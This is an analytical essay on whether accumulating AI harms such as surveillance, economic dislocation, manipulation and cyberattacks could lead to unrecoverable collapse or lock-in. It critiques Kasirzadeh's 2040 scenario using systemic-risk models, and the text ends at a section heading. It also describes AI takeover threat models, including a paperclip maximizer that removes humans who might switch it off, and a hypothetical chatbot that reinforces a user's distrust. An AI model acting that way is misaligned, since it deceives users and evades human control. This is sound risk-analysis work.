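# When non-extinction AI harms could compound into an unrecoverable civilizational trajectory

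## What would make a harm to civilization unrecoverable

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could otherwise have become. Most writing on the subject concerns extinction, whether by asteroid, engineered disease or an AI system that escapes human control. The second kind of catastrophe leaves survivors, who might live on after a collapse that nobody ever repairs, or under a bad order that nobody can change. AI could conceivably help bring about either one through harms that fall far short of killing everyone. Whether such harms amount to an existential catastrophe depends largely on whether the damage can be repaired.

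### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal harm kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. If realized, an existential risk would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential."

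The bar for unrecoverable harm is high. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a "Nazi-style Reich" lasting a decade as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He used "endurable" in a technical sense that doesn't make such events less terrible for the people living through them, and he noted that the same Reich could be terminal for the groups it persecuted.

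In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) reworded the second half of his 2002 definition of existential risk as the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" and divided existential risks into four classes. The first is extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the highest level of productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly attain. This class includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers and a plateau on which a stable global regime blocks further change. The third is flawed realization, in which humanity reaches maturity, but in a form that nobody can feasibly put right and that yields only a small part of the value it might have had. The fourth is subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes wrong.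 Bostrom set this class aside for practical purposes, since people today can do little about it beyond getting the start right.

Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). In *The Precipice* (2020), he distinguishes three outcomes: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), and a world whose civilization is intact but stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). Ord described the last two in an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog. In the collapse, a catastrophe wrecks both civilization and the environment, and the survivors remain foragers forever. In the dystopia, which Ord called "a world in chains," a totalitarian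 regime gains global power and holds people in extremely constrained lives.

Both leave people alive, possibly billions of them in the second case. They count as existential because Bostrom and Ord measure the loss by the future that no longer happens, and deaths are only one way to lose that future. The victims may not notice the loss. According to a summary on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), Ord's dystopias include some that nobody wants, some that a few people impose on the rest, and some that most inhabitants want. A world that never recognizes some serious injustice would be an example of the last kind.

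### Collapse and lock-in

Civilizational collapse means a large, lasting fall in population or in political and economic complexity across most of the world. It destroys power stations, supply chains, skills and working governments, so the survivors may want to rebuild but lack the means.

Lock-in is a state of affairs that sustains itself so firmly that no realistic way to change it remains. A locked-in civilization keeps its capacity, and may even increase it, but loses the ability to change course, whether through elections, courts, strikes, revolt, pressure from other countries or a change of mind among its leaders.

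Evidence that a society could collapse and evidence that its government is becoming locked in can point in different directions. Suppose a fault at a single substation blacks out every province of a country for three weeks. The blackout is evidence of fragile capacity, but it is almost no evidence about whether citizens could remove their government. It even counts slightly against lock-in, because surveillance cameras and databases need electricity. Now suppose police in the same country arrest the organizers of a march before anyone has gathered. Opposition is evidently getting harder, but the state is working well, which is evidence against collapse. Treating both events simply as signs that "civilization is in danger" hides this difference. A ruler might use the blackout to suspend elections and never hold them again, but that link between the two dangers is a further claim that neither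 event supports.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly distinguishes between extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment, and warns that avoiding one does not show that humanity has avoided the others. In their account, disempowerment can begin without a disaster, as people hand over consequential decisions and gradually lose influence until they no longer have the means to regain it.

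Lock-in is the harder of the two ideas to define. Defining it as a state that nobody can leave would exclude a central case described in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), in which rulers could change society at any time but never do. *Persistent Path-Dependence* prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a serious chance afterwards. This makes lock-in a matter of degree. It also means that a "realistic route" out has to include the chance that the people in charge will relent, which is hard to estimate for any regime, especially a future one.

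### Severe, long-lasting and unrecoverable

A severe harm may not last, and even a lasting one may be recoverable. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council, uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that might kill 10 to 25% of the world's population or drastically change society's course, but from which society may recover. Existential risks are the extreme cases of global catastrophic risk. According to the review, these definitions are not settled.

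People have recovered from many severe harms. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, and the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes both as catastrophic, its term for disasters that allow eventual recovery. It puts several AI harms in the same class, including mass unemployment that destabilizes whole economies and surveillance that gives authoritarian governments control over hundreds of millions of people. It classes a totalitarian regime as existential only when the regime is stable and nobody can remove it.

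A long-lasting harm can still be recoverable. Bostrom counted even a worldwide "dark ages" as endurable, provided that it ended. Recovery also doesn't have to restore the old world. Sienicki and Sienicki ask only whether enough capacity for a viable human future survives or can be restored, whatever institutions and technologies that future has. In a definition quoted by Sundaram and Mani, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on these risks, asks instead whether survivors have the means to rebuild society to current living standards. A world that settled permanently at the living standards of 1900 would fail the institute's test but might well pass Sienicki and Sienicki's.

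Someone who claims that a harm would be unrecoverable must explain what would prevent recovery, however great the damage. Bostrom argued in 2013 that people might be expected to rebuild eventually even after a thermonuclear war had completely collapsed global civilization, so a plausible story of permanent collapse needs "an account of why recovery would not occur." In 2002 he had suggested one possible reason, that earlier generations have used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, and a second industrial revolution might lack the fuel it needs. He also noted that surviving knowledge would make rebuilding easier. At the time he judged outcomes in which humanity survives but never advances to be much less probable than sudden extinction. Grey and Segerie, citing later work, also give an unrecoverable collapse an extremely low probability.

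The same demand applies to lock-in. Rulers die, their subordinates quarrel, foreign powers interfere, and children reject their parents' beliefs. An argument that a dictatorship could be permanent has to explain what would stop all of these. Bostrom's early sketch was a world government that used advanced surveillance or mind-control technology to protect itself from insurrection. This is the right kind of answer because it identifies an obstacle to repair, but it falls far short of showing that the obstacle would hold.

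Sienicki and Sienicki break the argument for catastrophe into six steps: a hazardous process has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, a civilization-scale catastrophe follows, preservation or recovery fails, and the outcome becomes existential. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. They decline to assign probabilities, but a hypothetical example shows why separating the steps matters. If each of the six had even odds once the previous one had occurred, the chance of reaching the existential outcome would be less than 2%. Other routes to that outcome would raise the figure, and some steps may occur together.

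Nobody can supply a track record of unrecoverable catastrophes, because humanity would not recover from the first one. Ord told Fitch that humanity learns well by trial and error but cannot risk the error here. Bostrom compares the situation to a cave that may contain a hungry lion, which is unsafe to enter for anyone who cannot tell whether it does. Both points are good reasons for precaution under uncertainty, but they do not explain why repair would fail. A reader can accept the case for caution and still doubt a particular story of permanent ruin.

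### How long is "permanent"?

Discussions of unrecoverable harm involve very different lengths of time. A 50-year dictatorship is effectively permanent for someone who is 30 when it begins. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong forum post about how lock-in might happen, applies the term to features of the world that stay stable for centuries, millennia or longer. *Weak point in "most important century"* concerns societies that AI might keep stable for billions of years, and its author, who relies on the idea elsewhere, concedes that his main treatment of it is "pretty hand-wavy." Bostrom, considering the lifetime of the universe, describes a delay of several million years, far longer than recorded history, as "brief."

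Longer spans are harder to defend. Bostrom observes that the longer the horizon, the likelier it is that civilization will break out of a plateau or a cycle of collapses, either upwards or downwards. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* goes further and treats a "permanent" collapse as a slow form of premature extinction, since a humanity stuck on Earth dies out much sooner than one that spreads beyond it. Short spans can still matter because a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one, which MacAskill (2025) calls "lock-in escape velocity" in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. For example, a regime that has secured only ten years may use that time to secure the next fifty.

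Literal impossibility of escape is too strict a test, as Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, brings out with an invented case. A global dictatorship takes over, and there is a chance of about 1% that somebody will overthrow it before humanity dies out. Greaves thinks this should still count as an existential catastrophe, and the definition she favours delivers that result. Write L for the fall in the expected value of humanity's future, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

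L(C) > α × L(X),

where X is immediate, painless extinction and α is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but would accept 50%. If life under the dictatorship is worth no more than extinction, and overthrow would restore everything, the takeover loses 99% of what extinction would lose. It qualifies easily.

In her second case, a dictatorship has used AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else still hopes, rationally, for a revolt that cannot succeed. Outsiders could not observe that the rule is permanent. Real regimes pose a milder version of this problem, because a dictatorship in its twentieth year looks much the same whether it has five years left or five thousand. It is better to ask which routes to recovery exist, who could take them, and what is closing them. The number of years a regime has held power is evidence on that question but cannot settle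 it.

### Feedback, cascades and resilience

Reinforcing feedback is a loop in which a change causes more of the same change. In a bank run, for example, some depositors withdraw their money, and others see the queue, take fright and join it, which makes it longer. In balancing feedback, a change provokes a response that limits or reverses it. If the central bank responds to the run by lending the bank enough cash to pay everyone who asks, the fear subsides and the queue shrinks.

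Suppose no such loan arrives. The bank can meet withdrawals up to a point, and then it closes. That point is a threshold, a level of stress at which behaviour changes abruptly. Some thresholds are tipping points, past which a system moves by itself to a different stable state. When the bank closes, its business customers cannot pay wages or suppliers, and the suppliers default in turn. This is a cascade, a failure that spreads from one system to others that depend on it. Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb such a shock and return to working order. The EA Forum similarly defines civilizational resilience as humanity's capacity to resist collapse or recover from it.

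Reinforcing feedback can make a harm grow without making it permanent. A bank run, for example, ends when the money runs out, if not sooner, and countries rebuild their banks. Anyone who argues that several harms could compound into an unrecoverable state therefore has to show both that the harms reinforce one another and that the resulting state would be hard to repair. Good evidence for the first claim is much easier to find than good evidence for the second.

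### Surveillance, automated violence and economic dislocation

The main candidates for this kind of compounding are surveillance states, automated violence and economic dislocation. A surveillance state uses AI to watch a population closely enough to find, deter or punish opponents, by combining data from cameras, phone records and online messages. Automated violence is the use of weapons that select and attack people without a human deciding on each attack, whether by an army abroad or by a government against its own citizens. Economic dislocation means job losses and falling wages too large for ordinary retraining and welfare to absorb, and the resulting political strain.

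None of these is unrecoverable by definition, and societies live with mild forms of each. Ord treats mass unemployment from AI as a risk factor, meaning that it might not ruin humanity's prospects by itself but leaves humanity less able to handle other problems. With the twentieth century in mind, he worries about the policies distressed nations might consider and the ideologies that might arise.

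The three are worth studying together because each could weaken a different way of correcting a government. Opponents can organize if they can avoid being caught, soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and workers can stop working. A state that no longer had to fear any of these would be hard to correct, and losing one might speed the loss of the next. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes the other endpoint, in which many smaller AI harms could erode resilience until a trigger causes unrecoverable collapse.

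## Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario of accumulating AI harms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out the accumulative hypothesis as an alternative to the usual picture of AI catastrophe. *Philosophical Studies* published a revised version in 2025. Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "perfect storm MISTER," in which familiar AI problems weaken the world until a cyberattack causes its collapse. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilization and rights infringement. She first set the scenario in 2035 and later moved it to 2040.

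### Two hypotheses

According to the decisive hypothesis, superintelligent AI threatens humanity through "abrupt large-scale events" that cause either extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The usual example is Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It gets rid of people because they might switch it off and it can use the atoms in their bodies.

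Under the accumulative hypothesis, less severe disruptions wear down society's resilience over a long period "until some stressor event triggers unrecoverable collapse." This doesn't require a superintelligence. The disruptions include misinformation, loss of privacy, biased decisions and malicious use, which are the usual subjects of AI ethics. Kasirzadeh aims partly to reconcile researchers who focus on these harms with those who focus on existential risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about existential risk, told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not think "existentially serious." If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the harms that concern Gebru could be an early stage of a process that ends in the kind of catastrophe Hinton fears.

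Kasirzadeh treats the world as connected subsystems and concentrates on three. The economic subsystem includes markets, investment and corporate strategy; the political subsystem includes regulation, elections and state surveillance; and the military subsystem includes defence and supporting intelligence. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligence has access to almost every important system, and all the feedback serves its goals. In an accumulative catastrophe, harms begin locally, only some critical systems depend on AI, and feedback runs in many directions. For example, layoffs might cause unrest, and a government might respond with surveillance that makes people trust it less.

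Both kinds of catastrophe can begin with a sudden event, but in the accumulative case the world could have survived the same event if it had come earlier. The hypothesis therefore depends on both the claim that the harms add up and the claim that the final collapse is permanent.

For the first claim, Kasirzadeh draws an analogy with greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but the total is dangerous. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, whereas a society can repair some damage between shocks. Suppose each year's disruptions reduce a society's resilience by 5 points out of 100. Without repair, it has no resilience left after 20 years. If it also repairs a fifth of the outstanding damage each year, the loss levels off at 25 points. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the hypothesis depends on harms that last or that reduce the capacity for repair.

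The second claim is easy to miss in the paper's main diagram because the diagram plots the severity of AI risk over time, not whether recovery is still possible. It marks existential catastrophe as a horizontal line near the top, and severity rises until it crosses that line.

### The world before the attack

The scenario opens in a world where AI runs many city services and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Deepfakes, AI-made recordings or images that pass for real, have become almost impossible to detect. Political actors combine them with individually tailored propaganda to swing elections and stir up unrest. Kasirzadeh supports the claim about detection by pointing out that no existing method reliably separates fakes from real recordings, but the social effects are assumed. People surrounded by fakes might believe them or stop believing anything, but they might instead rely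 more heavily on a few sources they already know, which would do much less damage.

Manipulation could also be more gradual. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a chatbot that keeps agreeing with a user who suspects that other people can't be trusted. No single reply would alarm a reviewer, but the user may find it increasingly hard to consider another view. They suggest investigating this possibility and don't claim that it is common. They also warn against assuming that everyone responds alike. In research they cite on adolescents, social media use was associated with better well-being for some, worse well-being for others, and little or no difference for the rest.

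The next letter stands for insecurity. Criminals use AI to break into household devices, at first to steal identities and later to build botnets, networks of hijacked machines that can flood a target with traffic. Power grids and communication networks become targets. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. As evidence, Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues used drug-discovery software to design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software generated thousands of candidates. This is good evidence that AI can help with design, but a laboratory would still have to make the substance and spread it. The pathogens play no part in the preprint's account of the collapse. If they did, the scenario would be much closer to the decisive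 catastrophes it is meant to contrast with.

Governments across the political spectrum also adopt AI surveillance, often in the name of national security. Kasirzadeh presents China's social credit system and the US National Security Agency's mass data collection as forerunners. People censor themselves because they know the state is watching, public debate narrows, and trust in the media and institutions falls. Some evidence supports the claim about self-censorship, including research by Murray and colleagues in Uganda and Zimbabwe, which the published paper cites.

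The step from self-censorship to a society that can't cope with an emergency is much longer. A government that can track everyone might handle a riot better than one that can't, as long as its computers have power. Surveillance contributes to this collapse mainly by eroding trust. Its more obvious effect is to make a government harder to remove, which makes lock-in more likely but does little to cause the blackout or the disorder that follows.

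The economy weakens at the same time. AI helps to create investment products that buyers can't easily tell from safer ones, and trading programs react to market signals so quickly that they cause flash crashes, which are sudden, steep falls in prices. Flash crashes have already happened, but they are usually brief, so any lasting harm has to come from the loss of confidence afterwards. In the published version, nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared by 2040. The scenario assumes this figure without basing it on a forecast. It amounts to losing a little over 3% of the remaining old jobs each year for 15 years. How much harm this would do depends on how many new jobs appear and whether governments share out the gains.

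Rights infringement, the last of the six risks, has largely the same effects as surveillance: lost privacy, chilled speech, and profiling that puts some groups under unjustified suspicion. It also adds a sense of grievance. People whom an automated system has treated unfairly, without explanation, have less reason to cooperate with the authorities in a crisis. Because the effects overlap, treating the six risks as independent would count some of the damage twice.

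### From blackout to collapse

An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once, leaving billions of people without electricity. Already unstable markets crash. Protests and riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make larger errors as conditions change. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organize a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, in which states or armed groups may use AI without legal limits.

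The first links in the scenario are the easiest to believe. Communications depend on electricity, and banking, transport and medicine depend on both, so a long blackout would have widespread effects. Operators can restart a grid much sooner after an attack that trips switches than after one that destroys equipment for which they have no spares. The scenario requires a long blackout, so attackers would have to destroy such equipment or trip switches repeatedly.

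The unrest depends on the earlier loss of trust. Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulation matters most here, because the same blackout might have led people to volunteer in a society whose members trusted one another and their government. The mechanism is reasonable, but the story gives no way to tell how much trust a society can lose before people stop cooperating.

The step to war requires a larger assumption. Kasirzadeh suggests that desperation or opportunism could lead states and armed groups to attack. Both motives are plausible, but a government that can't maintain its electricity supply will also struggle to supply an army. Three inhabited continents still have electricity, along with the factories, engineers and food that the others need. For the collapse to be worldwide, the market crash and the wars would have to disable these continents too.

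Kasirzadeh addresses permanence in only one sentence, at the end of the story, writing that "not only is recovery extremely challenging, but the potential for irreversible collapse" is real. Recovery would be slow and very hard with grids down, markets in ruins and wars spreading, but nothing further happens in the story to make it impossible. The claim is also weaker than the hypothesis requires, since a collapse that could be irreversible might still be reversed.

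### Does interconnection prevent repair?

One of two objections Kasirzadeh considers is that past civilizations have collapsed without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected than any past civilization, so a failure in one region or sector can quickly become global. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

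This dispute is partly about the definition of "existential risk". Swoboda and colleagues propose using the term mainly for extinction, because most of the current debate about AI is about extinction. The 2040 scenario would not qualify under that usage, even if civilization never recovered. Ord's definition does include a permanent collapse, so the question of whether anyone could rebuild remains.

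A formula from Sienicki and Sienicki shows what the reply leaves out. Let p be the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe. Let Q be the probability that, given such a catastrophe, humanity avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment. The probability of an existential outcome by this route is then

p × (1 − Q).

Interconnection is a good reason to think that p is higher than it used to be, but the objection from history is about Q. Suppose tighter connections raise p from 5% to 20% while Q stays at 99%. The existential risk then rises from 0.05% to 0.2%. If the same connections also reduce Q to 90%, the risk rises to 2%. (These figures are illustrations, as Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate either quantity.) A defender of the 2040 scenario therefore needs to show that interconnection lowers Q.

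COVID-19 is a poor example for that purpose because the international connections that spread the virus also spread the scientific data and vaccines that helped contain it.

Other arguments are better. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a failure can delay its own repair. When communications go down, emergency teams can't coordinate, so the communications stay down longer. Safeguards that look separate may fail together because they rely on the same network or institution. A society might still have the equipment and expertise but be unable to get them to the right place. A global collapse could also remove the outside help that a single ruined country can usually draw on.

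All of this could make recovery much slower, and in some places might prevent it for generations, but it doesn't explain why recovery would fail everywhere and forever. Once the links between systems have broken, they can't carry new damage, and a town that has gone back to wells and local farms no longer depends on a distant power station. If the survivors still hadn't recovered fifty years after the blackout, something else would have to be holding them back. It might be the shortage of accessible fuel and minerals that Bostrom suggested in 2002, a war that never ends, or weapons that keep operating after their owners have gone. Each of these needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki also caution that a failure to recover by some chosen date doesn't prove that recovery will never happen.

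This gap bears on Kasirzadeh's conclusion that nothing about her hypothesis makes it harder to believe than its rival. In the paperclip story, the obstacle to recovery is obvious, because everyone is dead or a far more capable opponent is still in control. The 2040 story has no such opponent, so its ending is harder to believe, although its beginning is easier to believe because it doesn't require anyone to build a superintelligence.

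### Is the model too complex to use?

The other objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effects of so many small disruptions, which would make the model useless for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage, because the paperclip story, though simple and elegant, leaves out how AI interacts with real societies. Considering these interactions could help people build more resilient systems, and she hopes computer simulations will make the hypothesis more precise.

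Kasirzadeh is right that a model can be useful without predicting when a collapse will occur. A hospital manager who learns that the hospital's power, payments and patient records all depend on one data centre can do something about it. But a realistic model can still be hard to test. A fall in trust in government fits the story of erosion, but so does a later rise, which can be read as a temporary recovery. The model can't rule anything out until someone specifies how much erosion is dangerous, and Kasirzadeh leaves those thresholds to other work. In the published conclusion she concedes much of this objection by listing three unsolved problems: identifying when disruptions become critical, mapping how they interact, and calculating the combined risk.

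*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows what a simpler version might look like. It describes gradual loss of control in terms close to Kasirzadeh's and classes it as an unintentional, non-linear risk that involves many AI systems. Its flowchart leads from AI replacing workers to people who can't afford basic needs. Researchers could check each step, but the chain comes from the separate argument about gradual disempowerment and omits most of the interactions among security, politics and markets that the 2040 story is about.

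### Where is the resistance?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios like this one leave out most of what societies do when technology disrupts them. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes both Kasirzadeh's scenario and the account of gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues. In both, he says, feedback only makes things worse, with harms reinforcing one another while the public watches without responding.

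Jedlička thinks this is unlikely because people who lose their work or their freedom tend to organize. His examples include the Luddites, who attacked English textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. He imagines later conflicts between "AI-loyalists," whose incomes depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals," who have lost their jobs to AI. The radicals might be better organized than earlier displaced workers, since many of them would be skilled professionals. They might also act before they are harmed. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people's expectations of very powerful AI could cause before anyone builds it. Such an upheaval could redirect or stop AI's development.

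Jedlička also objects that gradual scenarios assume much the same technological change everywhere. The European Union has worker protections and welfare systems that might absorb some of the job losses. The Chinese Communist Party tightly controls AI use and public discussion of it, while the United States has relied more on voluntary standards. He draws his evidence for this objection mainly from Kulveit and colleagues, but it also applies to the 2040 story, in which very different governments adopt similar surveillance.

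A defender can answer that the scenario's feedback is not purely reinforcing. The 2040 story includes rival blocs, protests and wars. A note to the diagram of rising severity allows for local recoveries, and a footnote mentions a point at which negative feedback, another name for balancing feedback, "can no longer contain an escalating process." Kasirzadeh therefore assumes that societies push back but eventually fail. Still, the story includes little detail about how they push back, and its protests mostly add to the disorder. Fifteen years is long enough for several elections in most democracies, and a full account would explain why voters, courts and unions failed to repair enough of the damage in that time.

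Resistance might fail. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have considered whether unrest over automation could lead to a ban on AI. They know of no good historical example of labour unrest permanently banning automation in any field, and say it has usually brought only delays. They mention one small success in New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. They also note that unrest in one country has little effect on policy in another. Jedlička himself accepts that machine-breaking often had only a brief direct effect, and that a revolt can strengthen the existing order if the authorities suppress it. He also warns against survivorship bias, because societies that have corrected themselves so far may not be so lucky with AI.

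But balancing feedback can work without a permanent ban. If resistance wins better unemployment pay, legal limits on surveillance or backup systems for the grid, it may keep the damage from accumulating even as AI continues to spread. Resistance could also make matters worse. A violent backlash in the 2030s might end a surveillance programme, or it might be the shock that starts the collapse. Jedlička's argument gives reason to think a smooth slide into disaster is less likely, but he says some of the alternatives could still end in disempowerment.

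Differences between countries are harder for a defender of the scenario to account for. A permanent collapse has to reach every society, including those that adopted AI slowly or kept older systems working. One surviving region with industry and a functioning government could start a wider recovery.

### Warning signs and monitoring

People could also expect different amounts of warning under the two hypotheses. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, discusses this in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on an article by Cappelen and colleagues about how humanity might survive AI. In one of the article's survival stories, technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In another, people ban dangerous AI research, perhaps after a serious accident.

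Vredenburgh finds both less reassuring when the risk is accumulative. Fairly limited AI could still make institutions fragile if they all depended on it, and a useful accident might never happen. Her model case is a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual shortfalls didn't lead to stricter rules. The system absorbed shocks until reserves fell too low, then suddenly became vulnerable.

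This is a good example of hidden fragility, but also of a recoverable harm. Central banks learned from the crisis and made greater use of stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

She is less hopeful about the precautionary principle, which roughly forbids policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Each new use of AI adds only a little risk and may bring large benefits, so a regulator who considers one decision at a time may never find a reason to stop, because the danger appears only across the whole series. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem, but reply that a regulator would ideally also count how each deployment makes AI harder to remove later, and that the growing risk would at some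 point justify a ban. They admit that it would be hard to tell when that point had come.

Kasirzadeh favours strict central control for decisive risks, possibly including a treaty like the one that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she suggests a network of local and regional bodies that would monitor AI's effects in their own areas, as environmental agencies monitor pollution. Developers would also have a regularly updated checklist of ways their work might contribute to larger risks. The published version adds that monitoring should cover interactions among harms and set thresholds for concern.

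Li and colleagues give three reasons slow harms are hard to monitor. First, these harms often lack a striking event that would attract attention. Second, their causes are difficult to untangle. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be contributing to the isolation, the person may be turning to it because they are isolated, or both. Third, the harms are hard to measure, because researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a period of time, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly.

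Local monitoring can also miss the danger in the 2040 scenario, which comes from several harms combining. One agency might record rising unemployment and another a series of minor intrusions into the power grid, without either finding an emergency. Someone has to put the reports together, much as a central bank can test many banks against the same shock. Surveillance is especially hard to monitor because the government that operates the cameras may also appoint the inspectors.

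Reports of harm would also provide little information about the capacity for repair, and the claim of permanence depends on that capacity. Monitoring bodies could test it directly by running a drill in which a region disconnects its AI systems, and timing how long its hospitals, water supply and payments take to work again.

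## Models of how shocks combine and spread

In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, damage in one system makes the others easier to damage. Researchers have studied this process in power grids, banks and ecosystems as part of their work on systemic risk, the risk that a whole system fails rather than just one part. They can explain in some detail how a small failure grows into a large one, but they have much less evidence on whether a society that failed this way would recover.

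### Hazards, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk

Lists of global dangers usually consist of hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics and hostile AI. Arnscheidt and colleagues (2025) argue that hazards are only part of the risk, and add vulnerability, amplification and latent risk. The AI examples that follow are hypothetical.

A hazard is the event or process that does the first damage, such as an AI system that breaks into the computers of electricity companies. Vulnerability is whatever determines how much damage a hazard does. If every hospital in a country used the same AI model to sort emergency patients, one fault could disrupt all of them on the same day. Amplification is the process that makes a catastrophe larger than its direct impact. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the delays cost billions of dollars in trade. In an AI version,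 purchasing software at hundreds of companies might respond to a false report of a grain shortage by hoarding grain, causing a real shortage.

A latent risk does no harm until conditions change. Suppose a grid operator lets AI run its control room for twenty years. The engineers who could have done the job by hand retire, and nobody notices the lost skills until the AI stops working.

Latent risk bears most directly on whether a catastrophe would be unrecoverable. Arnscheidt and colleagues share Bostrom's worry that survivors of a global collapse might lack easily reached fossil fuels. Survivors might also have lost the simpler techniques that modern technology replaced, and scattered groups might become too small to cooperate effectively and die out. The researchers call any reasoning about such a world speculative and think it unclear whether people could recover. Latent risk can also contribute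 to lock-in. For example, a face-recognition database may do little harm under a government that obeys its courts, but a great deal if a later government does not.

Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world is becoming more vulnerable because it is more interconnected, less diverse and more dependent on complicated technology. They borrow a thought experiment in which someone leans a hundred ladders against a wall and ties them together. Each ladder is then less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. AI could strengthen all three trends if thousands of organizations came to rely on a few models from a few companies. The thought experiment only illustrates a possibility, though, and connecting systems can also make large failures rarer, as researchers have found with power grids.

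The framework is most useful as a checklist. It draws attention to backup systems and lost skills, which a list of hazards would miss. However, it isn't intended as a complete causal model, and nobody could use it to calculate the probability of a collapse.

### How a crisis passes between systems

Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) define a global polycrisis as several worldwide crises that feed into one another and together seriously worsen humanity's prospects. In their account, a crisis begins when a slow stress meets a fast trigger. In the 2008 financial crisis, the stress was that banks had built up large holdings of opaque investments tied to overvalued houses, and many of them depended on one another's solvency. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which might have done far less harm in a sounder system.

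They picture a system as a ball resting in a bowl. Small knocks move the ball, but it rolls back. Stress makes the bowl shallower, so a knock that was once harmless can send the ball over the rim. They then list six ways trouble can pass between systems. The AI examples in the table are again invented.

| Link between systems | AI example |
|---|---|
| One stress weakens several systems | AI replaces many workers, which reduces tax revenue and also trust in elected governments |
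| One trigger starts several crises | A widely used AI service fails and stops card payments and hospital bookings on the same day |
| Stresses worsen each other | Poorer voters become more receptive to AI-made propaganda, which helps to defeat the welfare reforms that would have made them less poor |
| A stress in one system produces a trigger in another | Rival armies rush drones into service, and an accidental clash starts a panic in the oil market |
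| A crisis in one system adds to the stress on another, or triggers a crisis there | Trading programs cause a crash, and the government cuts spending on grid maintenance |
| Crises worsen each other | A blackout silences phones during riots, and the riots keep repair crews off the streets |

The first two need no feedback, since a single cause can do damage in many places. In a reinforcing loop, the effects must act back on their cause, as in the rows on propaganda and on riots. Many stories about compounding AI harms describe several problems with a common cause as a spiral, but the common cause shows only that the problems may occur together.

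In this model, a crisis ends when the system settles into a stable state, which may be a bad one. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues mention widespread poverty and political repression as one such state. They observe that slavery and imperialism did immense harm over long periods because they were stable. The model therefore covers lock-in as well as collapse, but it doesn't provide a way to predict how hard a bad state would be to leave.

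One of their proposed loops is relevant to surveillance states and economic dislocation. Economic turmoil helps a nationalist leader take power and weaken the courts. The leader cuts ties with other countries, which damages the economy further, then blames foreigners and minorities and gains support. They think this loop has operated in Venezuela, Russia, Turkey, Sri Lanka and several other countries. But when Sri Lanka's economy collapsed in 2022, protesters forced President Gotabaya Rajapaksa to flee the country and resign. Economic hardship can therefore bring down a ruler as well as entrench one, and the loop diagram doesn't show which effect will be stronger.

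### Networks that depend on each other

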